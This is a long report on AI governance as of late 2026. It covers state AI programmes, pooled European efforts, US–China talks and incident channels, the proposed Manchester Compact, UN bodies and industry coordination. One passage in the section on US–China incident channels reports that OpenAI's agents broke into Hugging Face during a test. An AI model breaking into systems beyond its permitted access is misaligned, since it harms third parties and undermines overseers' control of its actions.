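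*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists, among the common objections to an atomic-style agency, that AI can advance faster than international institutions can act. ITER's members took 21 years to get from a summit to a signed agreement. Intelsat's founders reached theirs two years after the American law of 1962, by starting with a small group of allies and leaving the permanent terms until later. Even two years is more than three times the average seven-month lag of Chinese models behind American ones. Countries negotiating at that pace would have to settle their votes and shares without knowing who would be ahead when the agreement took effect. The leading country might refuse for that reason, or it might accept more equal terms in case it lost its lead.

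## State-backed AI projects, national and pooled

Governments already spend billions of dollars on AI, mostly on chips and research for organisations in their own countries. Even under the shared European programmes, each member can still support its own companies.

### The Genesis Mission

The main American programme, the Genesis Mission, began with an executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it, and its director is Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science. Genesis is meant to speed up science, and the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) calls it an initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform". People have compared it to the Manhattan Project (FedScoop, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*), but a congressional commission used that name in 2024 for a different proposal,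 a race to AGI.

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly in kind, as computing time and access to their models. Nvidia accounts for $1 billion of this, AMD for $500 million and OpenAI for $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Anthropic and Google are also contributing. In-kind pledges are hard to value because the companies presumably set the prices of what they give.

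Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow about $468 million for work related to Genesis, but the chambers had not agreed on a final figure by late November. Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money was limiting the programme's impact. OpenAI alone has committed about ten times the agencies' $5 billion to computing power in 2026.

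Genesis Mission money goes to many separate research teams. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. Twelve of them share $159 million for a second phase. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026), one will build a computer simulation of a fusion device, another will try to cut the time needed to design specialised chips from months to minutes, and a third will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. None of this amounts to a general-purpose model that could compete with OpenAI's or Google's. Those companies take part as suppliers, and nothing in the programme requires them to share their frontier research with one another.

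### One Chinese project or many

China has a national plan for AI but no single national developer. In 2017 its government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. It also gave some large companies special roles, such as developing platforms for self-driving cars (Baidu) and medical imaging (Tencent). The "AI Plus" plan of 2025 concentrates on getting AI into factories, public services and consumer products. The state also set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025, and several cities subsidise the computing time that start-ups buy.

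China's leading models nevertheless come from four competing companies: Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is a listed company that has also invested in Moonshot. Z.ai comes closest to a state-backed laboratory because investment funds owned by several cities have bought shares in it, though those cities were partly competing to attract it.

China has many competing AI firms, much as the United States does, but its government has more ways to direct them. In 2025, for instance, regulators told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips. The Chinese government could probably force a merger faster than the US government could, and Hadshar and Davidson feared that a Western merger would provoke it to do so. It has not yet forced one. In negotiations over limits, Beijing could sign for all its developers, but it would then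 have to make at least four competing firms comply.

### South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates

In August 2025 South Korea's government chose five teams, led by companies such as LG and SK Telecom, to compete to build Korean models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. It set aside about 530 billion won ($390 million) and planned to eliminate teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped two, including the internet company Naver, which had used a component of Alibaba's Qwen model. A rule against borrowed components makes sense if the purpose is independence, but it makes the performance target harder to reach.

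India spends more on access to computing. Its IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, has a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. Much of it subsidises computing time, and by late 2025 the mission had made some 38,000 processors available to researchers and start-ups at reduced prices. It also supports a few companies, such as Sarvam, that train models for Indian languages.

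The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in working with American companies. The state-linked firm G42 is building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI is a partner in the first gigawatt. The country also has its own model builders, but K2 Think, a reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university released in 2025, started from an open-weight Qwen model. The Emirates will therefore host a great deal of frontier hardware, much of it running other countries' models.

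### Europe's "CERN for AI"

The European Union is the best test of whether governments will pool their AI projects, because its members already share a budget, a market and a supercomputing agency. Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024, while seeking a second term as president of the European Commission.

In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki called for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on no more than five campuses with fast connections between them. They argued that an institute of that size could compete with the leading private companies by 2026. They wanted it to have experienced leaders from industry, several levels of security, and dividends for the countries and companies that invested. A fuller design from the same think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, had an estimated cost of €30–35 billion over three years.

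The Commission responded by launching RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, in November 2025 with €107 million in planned grants, about a third of 1% of what the think tank had asked for. The grants will fund projects including models for materials science, a doctoral network and automated laboratories. RAISE has no institute of its own, and a Commission official described its job as "connecting the dots" between existing scientists, according to Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025). Nathan Benaich, an investor who spoke at the launch, said he had sat through three sessions on RAISE and still did not know concretely what it was. Others worried that, under the EU's normal grant procedures, projects might not start until 2028 or 2029.

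In June 2026 RAISE was still in a pilot phase and looking for members of its academic advisory board (ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026). In October the Commission announced in-kind contributions from companies and foundations, including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind (The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*). RAISE may well be useful to scientists, but although it has the name that supporters wanted, it lacks the money, chips and purpose they wanted.

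### The gigafactories

Most of the money is in a different programme, InvestAI, which von der Leyen announced in February 2025. It was a plan to raise €200 billion in public and private investment, and it included a set of very large computing centres called AI gigafactories. According to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*, the Commission has since cut the planned public support for these centres from €20 billion to €10 billion. It hopes that private investors will add at least €20 billion.

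Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* sets out the terms of the call of 30 July 2026:

| | Smaller sites | Larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| **Number** | Up to four | Up to three |
| **Processors, first phase** | At least 25,000 each | At least 40,000 each |
| **Processors, second phase** | At least 75,000 each | At least 100,000 each |
| **EU money per site** | Up to €500 million | Up to €1 billion |
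| **Countries taking part** | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

If all seven sites reached their second phase, Europe would have at least 600,000 advanced processors. That is more than the roughly 400,000 Reddel and Pataki asked for, counting two per GB200 superchip. But seven separate consortia would run the sites and rent the processors to many customers, so no single institution could direct them all towards one model.

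The European Commission expected four or five proposals for AI gigafactories and received 77, for 60 locations. Before a project can go ahead, its government has to promise to buy computing time from its own national site. This gives each government much more reason to want a gigafactory at home than to pay for a better one elsewhere. With seven sites for ten countries, most of those that want one could get one. The rules do allow cross-border sites, and Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026).

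Eighteen of the EU's 27 members have together pledged about €3 billion for AI gigafactories. The other nine, including the Netherlands and Romania, have pledged nothing. Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI* quotes a letter in which the Dutch government said that its budget had no room for the commitment and that it preferred to expand its AI infrastructure more flexibly. Some countries had already paid for smaller computing centres and wanted to concentrate on those.

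**Private partners.** Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, while private partners have to finance construction themselves. The EU's purchases may not exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match them. If the states only matched the EU, the two together would buy at most €1.02 billion of time from a €5 billion site with €3 billion of computing equipment, or about 20% of the total cost.

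Even that is uncertain, because the EU has committed only €1 billion so far, and the other €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that its members have yet to adopt. Investors also need customers for the remaining capacity. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, citing another outlet's interviews with people in the industry, reports that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender therefore allows large foreign cloud companies to become the main early customers, and the services they run there may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. The programme was meant to make Europe less dependent on American companies, but it could end up supplying them with computing power.

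These problems have delayed the project several times. The Commission once expected to choose the winners by the end of 2025. In October 2026 it moved its November deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids (Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). The lack of bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders often wait until the end. The next extension is stronger evidence of these problems, because EuroHPC JU, the agency in charge, gave bidders for the smaller sites until 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). By the end of November it had also moved the deadline for the larger sites to 30 December (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de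 la UE*).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay very regrettable and told ECO and other reporters in November that she hoped projects would start within a year. The winners then have up to 18 months to begin operating, so the first gigafactory might not open until 2029, four years after the announcement. e15 reports that one Czech bidder is already building a data centre near Prague and will run it whether or not it wins, so some of the public money may pay for capacity that would have existed anyway.

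### A shared European laboratory

Seven EU countries have proposed something closer to a common project. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, which is to set up a single non-profit laboratory. The French presidency values its first phase at more than €1 billion. About €800 million of that would come over five years from private partners such as AMD and the German group Schwarz, partly as computing time and engineering help, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The laboratory would belong to a consortium of the member states, hire its own researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. It should open in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research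 lab*).

The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million processor hours a year, equivalent to running about 11,400 processors day and night. If each processor were about as fast as an Nvidia H100, the laboratory would have less than 1% of the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

It could still do more with this than the comparison suggests. Even at a cautious estimate of their efficiency, 11,400 H100s would perform more than 10²⁶ operations in a year, over ten times what Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek needed to train V4 Pro. A laboratory that put most of its computing hours into one model might get within a year or so of the frontier. But it would need many of the processors in one place, researchers who knew how to use them, and a good deal of extra computing time for failed experiments.

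The founders do not seem to want this. They have in mind models of the physical world, new learning methods and tools for scientists, which are too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors. Funding this work is a reasonable use of public money. The laboratory would then be a research institute like CERN and would not aim to replace the companies that build today's most capable systems. The founders have not said whether it will publish its models' weights.

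Another European project does intend to build a large general-purpose model. In 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to develop an open frontier model that works in all 24 official EU languages (Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*). Researchers in an earlier shared effort, OpenEuroLLM, have used supercomputers in several countries to train a model with 9 billion parameters and work on one with 32 billion. Both are far smaller than the larger DeepSeek models, which have well over a trillion.

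### Pooling among middle powers

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that several together could keep some choice over the technology they use. Canada and Germany have done the most to act on this idea. They are funding LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with up to C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany. According to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026), LawZero wants to build advanced AI that understands and predicts the world without pursuing goals of its own. If this works, it could matter more for safety than another conventional model would.

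The two governments have also supported a merger between Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha. This is the only case here of two national developers merging. Both had fallen well behind the frontier and had little to lose by giving up their independence, so the merger provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI and Google would do the same.

In October 2026 Canada also joined the EU's supercomputing agency, which gives Canadian researchers a chance to use machines such as JUPITER in Germany. Canada is still building its own public supercomputer under a C$890 million programme and may later connect it to the European network (BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*).

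Switzerland has a more modest scheme, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN). The Swiss foreign ministry and its two federal technology institutes, ETH Zurich and EPFL, launched it at Davos in 2024 with partners that include Data Science Africa. It gives time on European supercomputers to researchers who lack computing power, particularly in poorer countries, for work on problems such as food and climate. Switzerland has also pursued a national project alongside this shared one, and the two institutes released a Swiss open model, Apertus, in 2025.

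On 15 October 2026, CERN itself signed a statement of intent with the French AI company Mistral to build Flare, a "Large Physics Model". According to CERN, the partners will train it on billions of simulated proton collisions. Physicists currently use a chain of specialised programs to reconstruct collisions from detector signals, and one model might do most of those jobs and also flag unexpected signals. The partners have announced neither a budget nor a timetable, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. Flare is a scientific instrument based on the methods of language models, and it has no bearing on who builds AGI.

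### Three questions for each pooled effort

A pooled effort is closer to a common project if it trains a frontier model, replaces national efforts or restrains anyone. None of the pooled efforts restrains anyone. The EU regulates developers through its AI Act, but that law applies whether or not a company uses a shared computing centre. The efforts vary more on the other two criteria.

| Pooled effort | Trains a frontier model? | Replaces national efforts? |
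|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | No, they rent out computing power | No, governments support sites at home |
| RAISE | No, it funds scientific tools | No, it connects existing institutes |
| European Future AI Initiative | Unlikely at first | No, national programmes continue |
| EUROPA | Intends to | No |
| LawZero | Wants to build advanced AI of another kind | No |
| Cohere and Aleph Alpha | Not so far | Yes, two companies become one |
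| ICAIN | No | No |
| CERN and Mistral | No, the model is only for physics | No |

Governments find it easiest to pool resources they can divide up again, such as computing hours and research grants. Sharing a single frontier model is harder because members have to agree on what it is for, where it is hosted and who controls it. The gigafactories' members avoided most of those decisions but still needed extra months to settle who would pay.

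### New developers or new users

Very few of these programmes have added a frontier developer. None of the ten organisations closest to the frontier in September 2026 began as a government project, although Chinese cities have helped Z.ai. Mistral, a private company, is the closest developer outside the United States and China and has the best chance of adding to the number of frontier developers. Since September, it has released a new open-weight model that it says can challenge its rivals. It is also planning European computing capacity with ASML (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*, 2026).

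The programmes mostly create users of AI. They pay for chips that people use to run or adapt existing models, and a large share of the money goes to American suppliers. The Commission, for example, has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories. Having these chips gives countries little say over what the next frontier model can do, but it does give them some protection. A hospital or ministry that runs an open-weight model on domestic machines can keep using it if a foreign supplier cuts off access.

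South Korea and the EUROPA consortium are trying to become developers themselves. If they succeed, a limit on frontier AI will have to cover more organisations, each funded by a government that may not want it to stop.

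## What governments have agreed with one another

Governments have signed many declarations about AI since 2023 and set up several forums to discuss it. A few of the resulting texts are legally binding, mostly in Europe. None commits states to develop advanced AI together, and no agreement between states limits how capable a model may be.

### Washington and Beijing start again

Talks between the United States and China matter more than any others because an agreement between them could cover all ten developers closest to the frontier. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to open a government dialogue on AI. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University.

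Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Washington treated the talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, whereas Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done.

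No second round followed. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. By then, the two governments had gone about two years without an official dialogue on AI (Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026)). China's commerce ministry says the first new session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). In meetings with Chinese officials that month, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, pressed for a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents.

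In 2024, White House security staff and the State Department led the American side. Moving the dialogue to the trade negotiators gives it regular meetings and senior attention, but also exposes it to disputes about tariffs and chips. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

### What the two governments published in September

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 26 September. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence). The next exchange was to take place by November. They had also agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

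The Chinese foreign ministry's statement was one page long and gave little detail, according to CBS News. It confirmed the channel and a dialogue, so the two accounts agree on the main points. They differ in three other ways:

- **The name.** The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though only for "applicable technologies" in the paraphrase by Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*. China's list of eight results, as summarised in Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a special supplement rather than the newspaper's own reporting, has an "artificial intelligence dialogue".
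- **The setting.** The White House presents the dialogue as something new and separate. The Chinese commerce ministry places the first session under the existing trade mechanism.
- **The purpose.** Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, was more concerned with what it must not become. He wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

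If "super intelligence" in the name meant only the most capable systems, an accident with an ordinary model might fall outside the channel, and American and Chinese officials could each think they had followed the agreement.

Neither government has defined an incident, which is the larger gap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at the time that it was unclear what events would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what one side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

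The main AI incident of the summer shows why the definition of a reportable incident matters. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as threats to national security. Under that rule, Washington might have decided that it did not need to warn China about one American company's agents attacking another American company. A rule covering any loss of control over a frontier model would have required a warning. Open-weight models raise a different problem, because a government may not know when someone abroad downloads a model built in its country and uses it in an attack.

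### What happened in November

Bessent described the plans for the dialogue shortly before Trump met Xi again. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he also said they would take the dialogue forward in Shenzhen, where Asian and Pacific leaders were meeting.

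Trump and Xi talked there for about an hour on 19 November. Neither government announced a separate round of the AI dialogue that month, and there seems to have been none. Bessent afterwards reported an understanding between the two leaders about military AI. He told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

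The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second would perhaps cover only the start of a large operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so outsiders can't tell which rule the leaders meant. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi as saying more broadly that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

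A comparable 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi was firmer. They agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. The new understanding covers far more weapons but has no agreed wording. Neither army has visibly changed its plans because of it, and the US defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command only seven weeks before the understanding.

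Trump said in the same week that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), he would accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". This is softer than his position in September, when he ruled out any brakes on AI. His remarks don't specify which regulations he has in mind. Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department had tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips.

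### The Manchester Compact

The most ambitious current proposal for a wider agreement comes from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. In September he said he would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee what he wanted the agreement to contain.

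UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about them.
3. Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
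4. AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The second guardrail is about exchanging information, the third is a shared standard, and the fourth is an aim almost any government could accept. Only the first, the principle of human control, could become a limit on development. Burnham's chief worry is recursive self-improvement, and if negotiators took this principle literally, they would have to forbid developers to let AI design its successors without supervision. As it stands, the guardrail describes how AI should turn out but not what a developer must do, or stop doing, when it can't be sure of that outcome.

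The timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI development. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham hopes that leaders will sign the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. If the recent trend continues, the best models will have gained about another 14 points on Epoch's index by then, roughly the current gap between the first-ranked developer and the tenth. The institute told Burnham that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but that on the current course capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*).

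The US government does not appear to have answered the proposal directly by early December, but it had already asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, says that few people know what form the compact would take, and that Burnham will probably avoid any major step in Miami and begin private talks instead. An official familiar with the discussions spoke of building something like a "coalition of the willing".

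If the United States and China stayed out, such a coalition would have a serious weakness, because it could not stop anyone from training a model in California or Hangzhou. Mistral, the leading developer outside those two countries, was nearly a year and a half behind the frontier in September. The members could still set conditions for selling AI in their markets, and Britain has some direct influence over Google DeepMind because the company has its headquarters in London.

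Burnham's supporters have in mind the precedent of Gordon Brown's use of the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis. But Brown was dealing with a disaster that had already hit most members, while Burnham is asking them to act mainly on a forecast. A cyberattack on Britain's welfare department in November, which he said AI had enabled, has made the danger easier to explain. His best asset is probably the AI Security Institute, whose expertise he has offered to other countries. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which gets around $10 million a year.

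### Calls and reports at the United Nations

AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2026. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) summarises the week for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI. On Monday, the UN's scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell speech on Tuesday, whereas Trump opposed any international governance of AI. On Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

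These calls are closer to collective restraint than anything in the texts Washington and Beijing published, because "pacing" implies that somebody would slow down. But a declaration by 22 governments imposes no duty on developers, and a briefing does not oblige the Security Council to decide anything. Either the United States or China could veto a resolution if one were proposed.

The General Assembly created the scientific panel in August 2025, together with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise the research each year without prescribing policy. Governments, companies and other groups take part in the dialogue, and the Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can inspect a laboratory or bind a state, and both exclude military uses. They could still help later negotiators,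 who will find it easier to agree on a limit if they already agree on what the danger is.

States discuss military AI in a separate forum, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At a meeting in New York in September, ministers and UN officials urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at the convention's review conference in November. Such a treaty would limit the use of AI in weapons, but companies could go on training more capable general models.

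### China's organisation and the safety institutes

China has proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in Shanghai in July 2025 and suggested basing it there. He said global rules on AI were too fragmented and offered to share Chinese experience and products with other countries, especially poorer ones. He did not name the members or describe any power over developers. As Li presented it, the organisation would exchange information and perhaps agree on standards. Countries with little say over AI may find that attractive. The organisation would also give them a reason to adopt Chinese models, much as Intelsat helped the United States win influence in developing countries.

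Governments that worry about the most capable models have mostly worked through their AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their risks. The institutes formed an international network in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. At the end of 2025 the institutes renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

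The network's members have tested models together and compared their methods. This work helps lay the basis for shared standards, because two institutes that test the same model differently may reach opposite conclusions about its safety. But the network has no authority over companies or its own members. The British and American institutes rely on developers' consent to test models before release. The United States has renamed its institute twice since 2025, and the latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, no longer includes the word "safety".

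### A small group of regular participants

Only a few states take part "actively and continuously" in the many forums on AI governance, according to Natorski (2025) in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from this claim and does not measure it. He tries to explain why there are large gaps in participation despite the number of forums, drawing on public documents from bodies such as the UN, the OECD and NATO, and on debates he observed at AI conferences until mid-2025.

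Better evidence comes from a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, which Natorski also uses. It examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that only the G7 countries, which do not include China, had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Low participation matters less for limits on frontier models, which few countries could train anyway, than for decisions about who should share in the benefits. But a limit that depended on controlling chips would eventually need the cooperation of the countries that host data centres, many of which have had little part in writing the rules.

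Natorski also finds that the documents usually describe AI as the start of a new era, as inevitable, and as a source of both opportunity and risk. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, China, the United States and 26 other countries warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but also praised AI's enormous promise. A government that treats a technology as inevitable has already set aside the question of whether to build it, which may help explain why states have found it easier to agree on principles than on limits.

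He also finds that companies and campaigners take part in many of these forums, but that states still set the agenda and decide what they will carry out. Most of their commitments are "soft law", which no court can enforce.

### Which texts bind anyone

The clearest exception is the EU's AI Act, which applies in 27 countries. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU has to notify the European Commission if it used more than 10²⁵ operations in training. It must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers and, if necessary, make them withdraw a model from the European market. The Act is a strong form of shared standards, but it does not prevent a company from training a model elsewhere or using it internally.

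A Council of Europe treaty, open for signature since 2024, requires the countries that ratify it to protect human rights and democracy when they use AI. It does not cover national defence and sets no limit on how capable AI systems can be.

| Text or forum | Binding? | Level of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | Exchanging information |
| US–China understanding on military AI | No published text | A limit on use, none on development |
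| Manchester Compact | Only a proposal | Information and standards |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | Exchanging information |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No powers stated when proposed | Information, perhaps standards |
| Safety-institute network | No | Information and groundwork for standards |
| Council of Europe treaty | On states that ratify it | Shared standards |
| EU AI Act | On developers selling in the EU | Shared standards, with power over sales |

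Nothing in the table pools frontier development, and none of these forums has pooling on its agenda. Researchers have suggested it. Natorski cites a review by Maas and Villalobos that found 47 proposals for international AI institutions and sorted them into seven functions, including joint research. Governments have shown much more interest in the other functions, particularly scientific reports and standards.

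### Whether talks lead to commitments

Some people see the talks between the United States and China as a first step. Xiao, who works on security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that the two countries can cooperate on practical matters while they compete and distrust each other. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, also in Beijing, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make relations more durable. There is some historical support for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But both followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the fear it caused probably did more to bring about the treaty than the hotline did.

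Others suspect that talks let governments look responsible while giving up nothing. The record since 2023 fits this fairly well. The leaders agreed in San Francisco to hold talks, their officials met once in Geneva, and then they had to agree to talks again in 2026. Between September and November the two governments published no definition of an incident and no rules for the channel. Kratsios's warning shows that at least part of the American government doesn't want the talks to go beyond dialogue.

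Two months is a short time to judge a new channel, and a government that wanted progress would also have begun with talks. The evidence so far doesn't show which reading is right, but it is a reason not to assume that talks will lead to commitments on their own.

A written duty to report would be a good test. It would define which incidents require a warning, set a deadline in hours, and list what the warning must contain. This would still be an exchange of information, but neither government could stay silent without breaking its word. States have drafted such rules quickly before. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, they adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. A reporting duty also avoids Kratsios's main objection, since two countries can promise to warn each other without creating a global authority.

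Advance notice of large training runs would be harder to agree on, because each side would have to disclose its plans as well as its failures. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile test, including the launch site and target area. A similar notice for AI might give a training run's size and start date without revealing the method. The American and Chinese governments would have to collect this information from their own companies, which neither would need to do for another round of general talks.

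## What AI firms have coordinated

Rival AI companies exchange some safety information, and three of them are setting up a joint standards body. The rivals have not publicly agreed on terms for slowing down. Each pause a frontier developer announced in 2026 applied only to its own models.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

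The charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2025. OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough to meet the condition, and it has never announced that one did. The clause also depends on one project being visibly in front. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.8 points on Epoch AI's index, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate, which is far too small a lead to show who will build AGI first. Following the clause would mean letting a careful rival win, but in October Altman told staff that OpenAI could not let itself fall behind. The promise may still be official policy, but it doesn't seem to guide OpenAI's decisions.

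### Two industry bodies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes guidance on testing and security. In 2025 its members agreed to tell one another about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. The forum cannot inspect its members or stop them from releasing a model. As of 2025, neither xAI (now part of SpaceX) nor any Chinese developer had joined.

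OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI around the turn of the year. It would set up a system for reporting incidents and help independent evaluators work inside AI companies, according to 虎嗅网. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a body of this kind to which companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Submission might later become a formal requirement.

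The founders still disagree about who should test the models. If the authority both wrote the rules and ran the tests, outsiders could suspect it of favouring the three companies that set it up. If it left the work to outside testers, somebody would have to pay them, give them enough computing power and persuade companies to show them unreleased models. Either way, the tester would learn a lot about each company's best work, which may be why the question is hard to settle.

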